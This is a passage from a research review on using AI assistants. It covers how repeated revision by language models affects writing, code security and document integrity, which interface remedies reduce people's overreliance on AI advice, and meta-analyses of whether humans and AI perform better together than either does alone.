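*The Dialog Trap* (Glauben, Zöll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct comparison. In this exploratory experiment, 304 people rated texts produced in four ways: by people alone, by people using ChatGPT without dialogue, by people in dialogue with ChatGPT, and by AI in dialogue with AI. Using AI could raise the quality, but dialogue often left the text no better than the first output and sometimes made it worse. The researchers call this a trap because people are easily drawn into a conversation with an AI. This fits Noy and Zhang's finding that editing ChatGPT's output added nothing measurable to the grades, though both experiments used early versions of ChatGPT.

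In *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to office work. They had 31 people answer questions about iPhones, such as whether a long app name can run over two lines, using a reference document that contained the answer. Each person wrote one reply without AI and three with a GPT-4 chat window. For one of those three, the window also suggested messages to send to GPT-4, and for another it listed key sentences from the document. GPT-4 also answered each question on its own, in a single attempt.

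Another 106 people then compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with an average of 1500:

| | All replies | Best seven replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 1592 | 1592 |
| Chat with suggested messages | 1525 | 1645 |
| No AI | 1501 | 1617 |
| Chat | 1486 | 1639 |
| Chat with key sentences | 1467 | 1623 |

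Across all replies, the chat window did not clearly raise quality, with or without the extra help. Replies written by GPT-4 alone had the highest average, 67 Elo points above the next group. On the usual Elo scale, a reply with that lead would win about 60% of comparisons, but the difference could be chance because there were only seven replies from GPT-4.

The paper's claim that suggested messages beat AI alone is based on the second column, which counts only each group's best seven replies. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which had only seven replies, so all of them counted, while the other groups could drop their 24 worst. Even people without AI beat GPT-4 on this measure.

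With the suggested messages, people could have GPT-4 summarise the document, paraphrase the question or explain what it could do. People who saw these messages got more useful responses from GPT-4, but the replies they went on to write weren't clearly better.

The conversations were also very short. Participants sent 130 messages while writing 93 replies with the chat available, and only four of those messages asked GPT-4 to edit a text. The experiment therefore shows what a chat window adds to a writing task but provides very little evidence about repeated revision.

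### Telling the model what is missing

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested revision itself, with a program in place of the user. They used 1,000 difficult problems, including essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten points that a good answer should meet. The models wrote an answer and then had up to four chances to revise it. In one condition they received no feedback and could stop whenever they were satisfied. In the other, they learned which points their last answer had missed. The table gives the share of answers that met every point:

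| | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told what was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, none of the 34 models gained or lost more than about three points, and they did not show the reversals that "Are you sure?" caused in some models. With feedback, most of the large models could fix nearly everything, so their main weakness was finding the faults. When the researchers shared only half of the checklist, the models handled those points well but still struggled with the others.

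The feedback after each draft listed what was still missing, based on the same checklist that determined the score. Few users know that much about what their text lacks, so the 98.4% is closer to an upper limit than to what users would get from an ordinary conversation.

Some of the gain might be possible without revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when the only feedback on its first answer was the complete checklist. Nobody tested how it would score with the checklist in the original request. If a user already knows what the text should contain, putting it all in the first message may work about as well as adding it later.

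### Damage to the parts that were fine

A model asked for a specific change also has to leave everything else alone. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), two of whom worked on the test with split instructions, examined this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using pairs of edits that cancel each other out. For example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

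The researchers tried this on documents from 52 professional fields, with ten pairs of edits in a row, and measured how much of the content survived:

| | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The best models of the 19 lost an average of 25% over 20 edits. A loss of 1.4% per edit adds up to that, because each edit starts from the already damaged version. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the document made them obvious. Python programs were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly.

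Each edit took place in a new session, so these losses come from repeatedly rewriting the document, not from the length of a conversation. The edits were much more demanding than most revision requests because they reorganised whole files, and nobody checked the document between edits. Correcting two dates in a one-page letter carries far less risk. Still, a user who reads only the part they asked to change would miss this kind of damage.

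### Twelve rounds of ideas, code and mathematics

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) compared three kinds of work by giving four models 50 tasks of each kind and asking for eleven revisions of every answer. Some requests were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"), while others named a direction, such as more novel or more practical ideas. From the second turn on, the model saw only its last answer and the new request, not the original task, which makes the test much harsher than an ordinary chat.

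For ideas, most of the change came in the first few rounds. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 first proposed swarms of small sensors that follow ocean currents. When the researchers repeatedly asked for something more novel and surprising, it proposed engineered plankton, then an ocean-wide mind of quantum-entangled organisms. By the twelfth turn, it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the ideas from 1 to 10. Originality rose from 6 to 9 by the third turn and stayed there, while feasibility fell from 5 to 1. Requests for practical ideas had the opposite effect, and Claude's scores for feasibility and clarity were nearly perfect by the eighth turn.

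The smallest model, Llama 3.1-8B, mostly repeated itself. After eleven requests for novelty, its text was more than 16 times its original length, but only about 8% of its phrases were new, compared with 84% for Claude.

Code mostly got worse. The two stronger models did best on the first turn, when Claude's programs passed their tests up to 90% of the time. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth turn. Under some vague requests, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Pass rates probably fell partly because the task was hidden, since a model that isn't told what a program is for can easily change something the tests depend on.

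Later turns seemed to help in mathematics. Averaged over all types of request, Claude's accuracy on very hard problems rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking the models to explain each step in more detail worked best, bringing Claude to 76% and Llama to 82%. Asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20%.

The figure for Llama is hard to believe. It would mean that a small model, unable to see the problem, overtook Claude on competition mathematics just by elaborating. A Gemini model marked the answers after reading all twelve attempts together with the official solution, and it may have been too generous to long, detailed ones. Until someone repeats the test with stricter marking, the result is weak evidence that elaboration helps this much.

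One example from the same experiment is easier to trust. Claude had to find the smallest number that satisfies a condition, and the right answer was 14. It began with 15, switched to 14 on the third turn, then went back to 15 on the seventh and kept that answer. The only request was to improve the solution. A user who stopped anywhere from the third turn to the sixth would have had the right answer, but couldn't have known from the requests or replies when to stop.

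### Secure programs that lose their safeguards

Programs can pass all their tests and still be open to attack, so repeated revision can do harm that the user doesn't notice. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, took ten programs that experts and software tools had checked for security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, with nobody correcting it in between. The researchers counted these flaws:

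| Request | All flaws | Critical flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

In one series, the AI removed the checks that keep a program from writing outside its own memory when it was first asked for speed. Programs had about two flaws on average in the earliest rounds and six in the last few. The paper also reports that critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds, but that can't be relative to the original programs, which had none.

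Because the programs started without known flaws, revision could only leave them as they were or make them worse. The same requests might have improved a badly written program. Adding features also means adding code, and longer, more complex versions tended to have more flaws. To find out how much harm the repeated rounds did, we would need to know how many flaws GPT-4o produces when it writes a program with all the same features in one attempt.

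The vague request harmed security less here than the more specific requests for features or speed. Features and speed compete with security, and those requests didn't specify which safeguards to keep. Even requests for security introduced flaws, sometimes because GPT-4o replaced a standard encryption function with one of its own.

An obvious remedy is to run an outside test after every round. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found that 43.7% of 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o ended with more flaws than they started with. They then added a security scanner that rejected any revision with a new flaw of a known type. But scanners look for dangerous code, so they can miss the removal of protective code, such as a function that checks user input. This hidden damage occurred in 12.5% of the series without the scanner and 20.8% with it. If both figures cover 96 series, that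 is 12 compared with 20, which could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the scanner prevented hidden damage.

A stricter system reduced hidden damage to 2.1%. Before each revision, it listed the parts of the program that protect against attack. It rejected any new version that removed one of them, failed the tests, changed too much at once or added a flaw the scanner could detect. Someone revising a letter could similarly list the facts that must stay the same and check every new version against that list.

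### Who writes the first draft

In the experiments without people, the model made all the revisions. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) instead had experts and non-experts write advertisements in one of three ways: alone, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the writing, or with the model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on their own text. The researchers then ran the advertisements on social media and counted the clicks.

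Non-experts wrote better advertisements when they used the AI as a sounding board, and their texts became more similar in content to those of experts. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan analyzed the texts and concluded that people anchored on the ghostwriter's draft. This presumably hurt experts more because their own ideas were better.

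This seems to conflict with Noy and Zhang's experiment, where ChatGPT wrote most of the text and the grades went up. One possible reason is that the studies measured quality differently. A grader reads many press releases in a row and rewards clear, complete writing, while an advertisement has to stand out enough for a stranger to click on it. Clicks have the advantage of coming from the people the text is for, but they don't show whether its claims are true.

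The assistant's knowledge of the writer can also matter. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for a lab-grown meat company. Everyone first took personality and creativity tests and answered an AI interviewer's questions about their work. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an assistant that had received all, some or none of this information.

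Campaigns written with the fully personalised assistant scored 0.59 points higher than those written with the ordinary one. A language model scored the campaigns, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of 200 human experts (a correlation of 0.72). When other language models did the scoring, the advantage was only about 0.35 points.

The paper's claim that these pairs achieved more than AI alone applies to creativity, measured by how much a campaign differs from the average one. All 100 campaigns that the AI wrote alone scored 8 out of 10 for quality, but they were much alike, with an average creativity score of 32. The average was 54 for people with the ordinary assistant and 52 for people with the personalised one. So having a person involved made the campaigns more varied, but personalisation didn't raise average creativity any further. Personalisation raised creativity only among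 the best third of campaigns, which is a weaker comparison because it also affected which campaigns were in that third.

People who sent more messages wrote better campaigns, by 0.06 points per message. However, people with the personalised assistant sent about two fewer messages than those with the ordinary one and still did better, so the correlation doesn't show that longer conversations improve the work. More motivated people may write both more messages and better campaigns. Part of a long conversation may also go into explaining things that the personalised assistant knew from the start. In line with this, the ordinary assistant's replies late in a conversation resembled the personalised assistant's first replies more than its own.

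### Task, feedback and outside tests compared

The experiments without people differ in several ways at once, so a success in one and a failure in another rarely have a single explanation:

| Work | Request | Test between rounds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam problems (Lee and colleagues) | None | None | Almost no change |
| Exam problems (same) | Names the missing points | Marking checklist | Large gains |
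| Ideas (Javaji and colleagues) | "More novel" | None | More original, less feasible |
| Code (same) | Vague, or a direction | None | Fewer programs pass |
| Mathematics (same) | "Elaborate" | None | Large gains, doubtful marking |
| Secure code (Shukla and colleagues) | Vague, or a direction | None | New flaws |
| Secure code (Chen and colleagues) | Various improvements | Scanner | Hidden damage remains |
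| Secure code (same) | Various improvements | Scanner, tests and protected parts | Little hidden damage |
| Documents (Laban and colleagues) | Exact instructions | None | Gradual losses |

The strongest evidence concerns feedback, because Lee and colleagues kept the problems and models the same and changed only the feedback the models received between rounds. The evidence on types of task is weaker. Code did worse than mathematics in the twelve-round experiment, but most of the programs worked at first while most of the mathematical answers were wrong, so the code had more room to get worse.

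An outside test helps only with what it measures. A checklist that covers everything the examiner wants can guide a model to a nearly perfect answer. A scanner that looks for known flaws can fail to detect a missing safeguard. Writing often has no such test until it reaches its audience, so the user has to find the faults, and people often missed them in the planted-error experiments.

Pointing out a specific fault is also more useful than asking for more of some quality. A request to change thirty days to sixty in a letter is complete once that change is made. Requests for "more novel" or "faster" don't specify how much is enough, so after eleven of them the model is still making changes in the same direction, and whatever the user didn't mention gets worse.

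## Ways to get people to check

A user without a checklist or a scanner has to find an answer's faults without help, so researchers have tried changing what the assistant shows and when. Most of these changes make people warier of right and wrong answers alike. The few that help people identify wrong answers mostly give them something to check the answer against.

### Waiting or answering first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and planned pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants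 saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others faced one of three obstacles:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to answer first and could then change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image.

Answering first works against anchoring, and the wait gives people time to form a view of their own. The table shows how often participants found the ingredient that needed replacing:

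| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with an obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles lowered the overreliance rate from 64% to 48%, but the score over all meals hardly changed. We can infer from these averages that accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Per 100 meals, the obstacles prevented about five errors where the AI was wrong and caused about four where it was right. The three obstacles didn't differ clearly from one another, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anchoring or haste was the bigger problem.

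Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more on the full task of choosing both ingredients correctly. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles raised success on that task from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. The two groups gained about equally at just finding the ingredient to replace.

Forcing doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

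### When rejecting more errors doesn't raise the score

The formula for a pair's score explains why a remedy can lower overreliance without improving the results. Let *p* be the assistant's accuracy and *c* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user then gets right. If a remedy lowers the overreliance rate by Δ*o* and raises the underreliance rate by Δ*u*, and *c* stays the same, the score changes by

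(1 − *p*) × *c* × Δ*o* − *p* × Δ*u*

Suppose a remedy cuts overreliance by 20 points, and users repair half of the errors they reject. If the assistant is right half the time, this adds 5 points to the score, and the remedy still helps as long as underreliance rises by less than 10 points. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, it adds only half a point, and a rise in underreliance of just over half a point cancels that gain. Many experiments use assistants that are wrong 25% to 50% of the time, which makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate one.

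A low *c* has a similar effect, since replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't raise the score.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

Both problems appear in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, who gave 400 people two difficult law-school reasoning questions and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice with an explanation, and each of the others saw one of three changes:

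- A disclaimer at the end, beginning "Remember to verify this information". It reminds people that the assistant can be wrong.
- Red or pink highlighting on words the model had been less sure of choosing. It shows people where to direct their doubt.
- An argument without its conclusion, so that people had to work out the answer it supported. It makes copying harder.

The next table covers the reasoning questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

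| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Missing conclusion | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance, and so did leaving out the conclusion, but people in both groups also seem to have followed good advice less often. None of the changes made answers clearly more or less accurate than plain advice did. Only 36% of people's first answers were right, which means many people who resisted wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own.

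The disclaimer looks best, and Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance on these questions because the ratio of the two columns rose from 1.17 to 1.62. However, this was the only clear result among twelve such comparisons across the two kinds of task, and one clear result in twelve would fairly often appear by chance. The disclaimer didn't clearly improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

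When the advice in the bean task left out the conclusion, people had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time spent on their first answer, people given this kind of advice also spent nearly twice as long on it as people who saw plain advice. Average error across all groups was 46% before the advice and 47% after it.

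A more basic weakness of highlighting is that it marks uncertainty about the next word, which may have little to do with whether a claim is true. In the tenant's letter, a model might give "Yours sincerely" and "Kind regards" similar probabilities but give "thirty days" a high one, even if that number is wrong. A reader who trusts the highlighting would then check the sign-off instead of the number. In the earlier medical experiment, shading individual words even made people agree with the AI more often.

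### Explanations and sources

Explanations and links could make checking easier, which matters when people skip it because of the effort. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both with 308 people and a set of obscure factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. A made-up assistant called Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both:

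| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per question | Wanted to ask a follow-up (answer right / wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 58 s | 71% / 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 64 s | 28% / 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 79 s | 34% / 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 82 s | 13% / 26% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones, which few other remedies do, and added about 20 seconds per question.

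The best format depends on the assistant's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, sources alone would beat an explanation alone only at accuracies below about 75%. Above that, the explanation's extra persuasiveness would do more good than harm. Giving both would beat sources alone at accuracies above about 57%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking was voluntary, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Even the people who clicked were usually wrong, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

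Explanations and sources also made people less interested in continuing the conversation. About two thirds wanted to ask a follow-up question when they had neither, but only about a fifth did when they had both. Still, sources seem to have helped people choose when to ask. People who had sources wanted to ask more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, while those without sources showed no such tendency. Participants could write a question but never saw a reply, so we don't know whether asking would have helped.

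People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. In one contradictory explanation, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three explanations contained contradictions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

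Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations can help people much more on some tasks than on others. They compared explanations with the AI's probabilities for each possible answer, a more detailed way to express doubt. One experiment used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and another used law-school reasoning questions. The AI was right on six of every ten questions in both:

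| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Law-school questions, answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Law-school questions, AI explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Law-school questions, expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Law-school questions, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

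On the law-school questions, people with AI explanations scored well above the AI's own 60%. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, probably because each question gives all the facts needed to answer it. A reader can therefore test each step of the argument against the text, which isn't possible with a paragraph about the water content of skin. Explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles, possibly because people had to match a description in words to a pattern of shapes. Similarly, in the maze experiments, a drawn route helped people but a written one didn't.

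The evidence is limited because each condition had only 20 people. On the visual puzzles, the differences between the kinds of support could all be due to chance. The explanations and probabilities for those puzzles also came from different AI systems, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

In a smaller experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues revealed the parts of the AI's response one at a time. Accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw its explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer and rose only after the explanation.

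### Several answers at once

Another remedy, aimed at satisficing, is to show people more than one answer. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, or 84% with five advisers. AI systems often share training data and make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people make 50 predictions each with one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Participants answered first and then saw the advice. With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for predicting whether someone had a high income, and from 64% to 68% for predicting whether a speed dater wanted a second date. It didn't clearly rise for predicting whether a defendant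 would reoffend. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task.

What people did depended heavily on whether the three advisers agreed:

| | Changed a wrong answer when the majority was right (all agree / one dissents) | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong (all agree / one dissents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
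| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissenter made people much better at resisting a wrong majority but much worse at following a right one. This is partly sensible, since unanimous advisers are usually right more often than divided ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that showing the separate assessments made the advice more persuasive without making errors easier to detect. Outside the experiment,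 agreement often does mean the advice is more likely to be right, so following it more readily could be reasonable.

Seeing a conflict can at least make people read more carefully. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three AI passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages named the United Kingdom, the right answer, and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable but understood the material better, especially with two passages. The experiment measured comprehension, which is related to reliance, but it doesn't show whether people would have acted on the wrong answer.

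Showing several answers helps only if at least one of them avoids the mistake. If the tenant asks for three letters without providing the lease, all three may give thirty days, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look more certain.

### Questions that make the user reason

An assistant can also ask questions about its own answer. Under the tenant's letter, it might ask, "What does your lease say about notice?" Unlike a clarifying question, this comes after the answer, and it is meant to counter the tendency to read a finished answer without thinking it through. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends such questions and cites research in which they helped people spot logical fallacies. Microsoft also warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

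The results of a test on longer tasks are hard to interpret. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, the assistant showed a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to say what the assistant had assumed in one of its steps. A second group had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

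People asked to consider assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, while those asked to consider a changed step missed the most. These two groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed clearly from the control group. The question about assumptions didn't noticeably increase the mental effort people reported.

After adjusting for personality, experience with AI and differences between tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that people who considered assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. They describe this as consistent with their other results, but it points in the opposite direction. The adjusted analysis also makes tasks with errors look easier than those without, whereas the raw figures show the reverse. The researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback in this analysis. The experiment is weak evidence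 either way, because the assumption question was clearly better than no question if they did, and harmful if they didn't.

### Teaching people to keep asking

There is little direct evidence on whether encouraging people to iterate improves their answers. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. The same people then tried the questions again after seeing examples of follow-up messages, such as requests for sources or "I think you are wrong. Try again".

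The examples changed what people did. ChatGPT provided sources in 30 of the second attempts, up from 17 of the first. But in 44 of the 47 repeated questions, people gave the same final answer as before. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer on the second attempt. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, sometimes because ChatGPT had repeated the same answer.

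The 44 unchanged answers out of 47 are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the original 48 cases, which left few answers to correct. Nobody repeated the questions without the examples, so the three improvements could also have come from trying again. The study also had too few people to rule out a useful effect.

Recchia and colleagues tested related advice in two larger experiments. Neither tips on cross-examining a model nor a list of things to look up made people more accurate than the model alone. The experiments didn't test lasting training, in which people practise on answers with known errors and then learn which errors they missed.

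Practice at sending generic messages such as "Are you sure?" may also not help much, because they give the assistant no new facts. Training people to open the lease and quote the clause would probably help more.

### Why people dislike remedies that work

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people rated the advice as less helpful with each of the three changes than without. With highlighting, they also thought the advice was less accurate and said it gave them less confidence, although it was no worse than the plain version.

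Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings, but their evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.9 with immediate advice and 3.7 with an obstacle. That difference could be due to chance, and so could the difference in how much people wanted to use the system. People did find the system more complex with an obstacle. The reported trade-off comes largely from correlations. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but trusting people may copy its answers more whatever the design.

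A simpler reason to expect dislike is that a remedy takes time or effort on every answer but helps only on the wrong ones, and people often never learn which errors they avoided. Suppose a 30-second wait lowers the overreliance rate by 16 points, as the obstacles did on average for finding the ingredient. If the assistant is wrong a quarter of the time, 100 waits take 50 minutes and prevent people from adopting four errors, or one for every 12 or 13 minutes of waiting. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the same waits prevent 0.8 errors, or about one per hour. By the checking rule, an hour of waiting to prevent one error may be worthwhile for a lease but not for a dinner recipe.

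An assistant could instead interrupt people only when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues estimated how well this would work using the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities beside the visual puzzles. They accepted the AI's answer automatically whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and used the person's answer otherwise. This raised the score from 60.5% to 69.5%, mostly because people could no longer reject right answers. The researchers worked out the rule after collecting the answers, so a new group might gain less. The rule also depends on the AI being less sure when it is wrong, because any error it makes with high confidence goes through unchecked.

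## Team performance and later work without the assistant

Cohen and colleagues' confidence rule raised the score by overriding people whenever the AI's confidence in its answer was high. Whether that counts as better teamwork depends on whether the score is compared with that of the person alone, the assistant alone, or both. It also matters whether the person can still do the task later without the assistant.

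Researchers call an improvement on the person alone human augmentation. Human-AI synergy is a stricter standard, because the two together have to beat whichever of them does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
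| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with the AI than alone, but the AI alone would have scored 4 points higher still, so this was augmentation without synergy. On the birds, the pair beat both people alone and the AI alone. If the pair had scored 78%, it would still have beaten the AI alone, but people alone would have done better.

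Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

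The shortfall was 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, the pairs were 0.19 ahead. That lead could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task is clear.

Which partner was better at the task mattered even more. Pairs beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. People made the final decision in nearly all of these experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is good at a task also knows better when to overrule the AI. A simpler reason may also be that a person who mostly keeps their own answers starts close to the better partner's performance if they are the better partner, and well below it if they aren't.

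### Stronger models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find newer experiments with generative AI and extract their results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

The change in the shortfall from 0.23 to 0.35 doesn't show that teamwork has got worse. Only 54 of the 451 experiments compared the pair with both partners alone, and without eight outliers the shortfall is 0.20. Both analyses are probably a little too pessimistic about synergy, because they compare the pair with whichever partner scored higher alone, and the higher score tends to be the luckier one. Still, neither analysis gives any evidence that better models produce synergy by themselves. ChatBench fits this pattern,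 while people in the Oxford medical experiment did no better with a model than without one.

Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. But dividing the work makes sense for the tenant's letter, because the tenant can read the lease and the assistant can write good prose. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that one partner can't do alone, and an assistant that has never seen the lease can't reliably write this letter. We can therefore learn little from the averages about conversations in which the user supplies facts that the assistant lacks.

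### When a weaker reviewer can still add accuracy

A reviewer who is worse than the model overall can still improve its answers by correcting more of them than they spoil. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much room there is for this. They used 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took the most common answer. A Claude Sonnet model answered the same questions. Out of every 100:

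| | People right | People wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| AI wrong | 12.7 | 22.0 |

The AI scored 65.3% and the people 62.5%. Choosing the right side every time would score 78.0%, but nobody knows in advance which side is right. The researchers' rules for choosing, mostly based on confidence, captured almost none of the possible gain. Even with the best rule in each of 260 set-ups, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the people.

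People were less useful as a check on the AI when they saw its ideas first. With Sonnet's three most likely answers and the reasons for them, people correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. They did better on the questions Sonnet had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%). But they could correct only about 7 of Sonnet's errors per 100 questions, down from about 13. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. The researchers also selected tasks on which models often fail, so people would have less to correct in ordinary use.

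It may therefore be better to give people only some of the questions, since they then have to beat the model only on those. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a reviewer gets 74. On the 20 questions where the model is least sure, it gets 12 right and the reviewer gets 14. Sending only those 20 to the reviewer raises the score from 90 to 92.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a fact-checking AI was more accurate than a typical person overall but less accurate than people on questions where its confidence was low. In other tasks, people don't always do better on the low-confidence questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI got 37.7% of them right and people without help got 28.4%, so handing those questions to people would have lowered the score.

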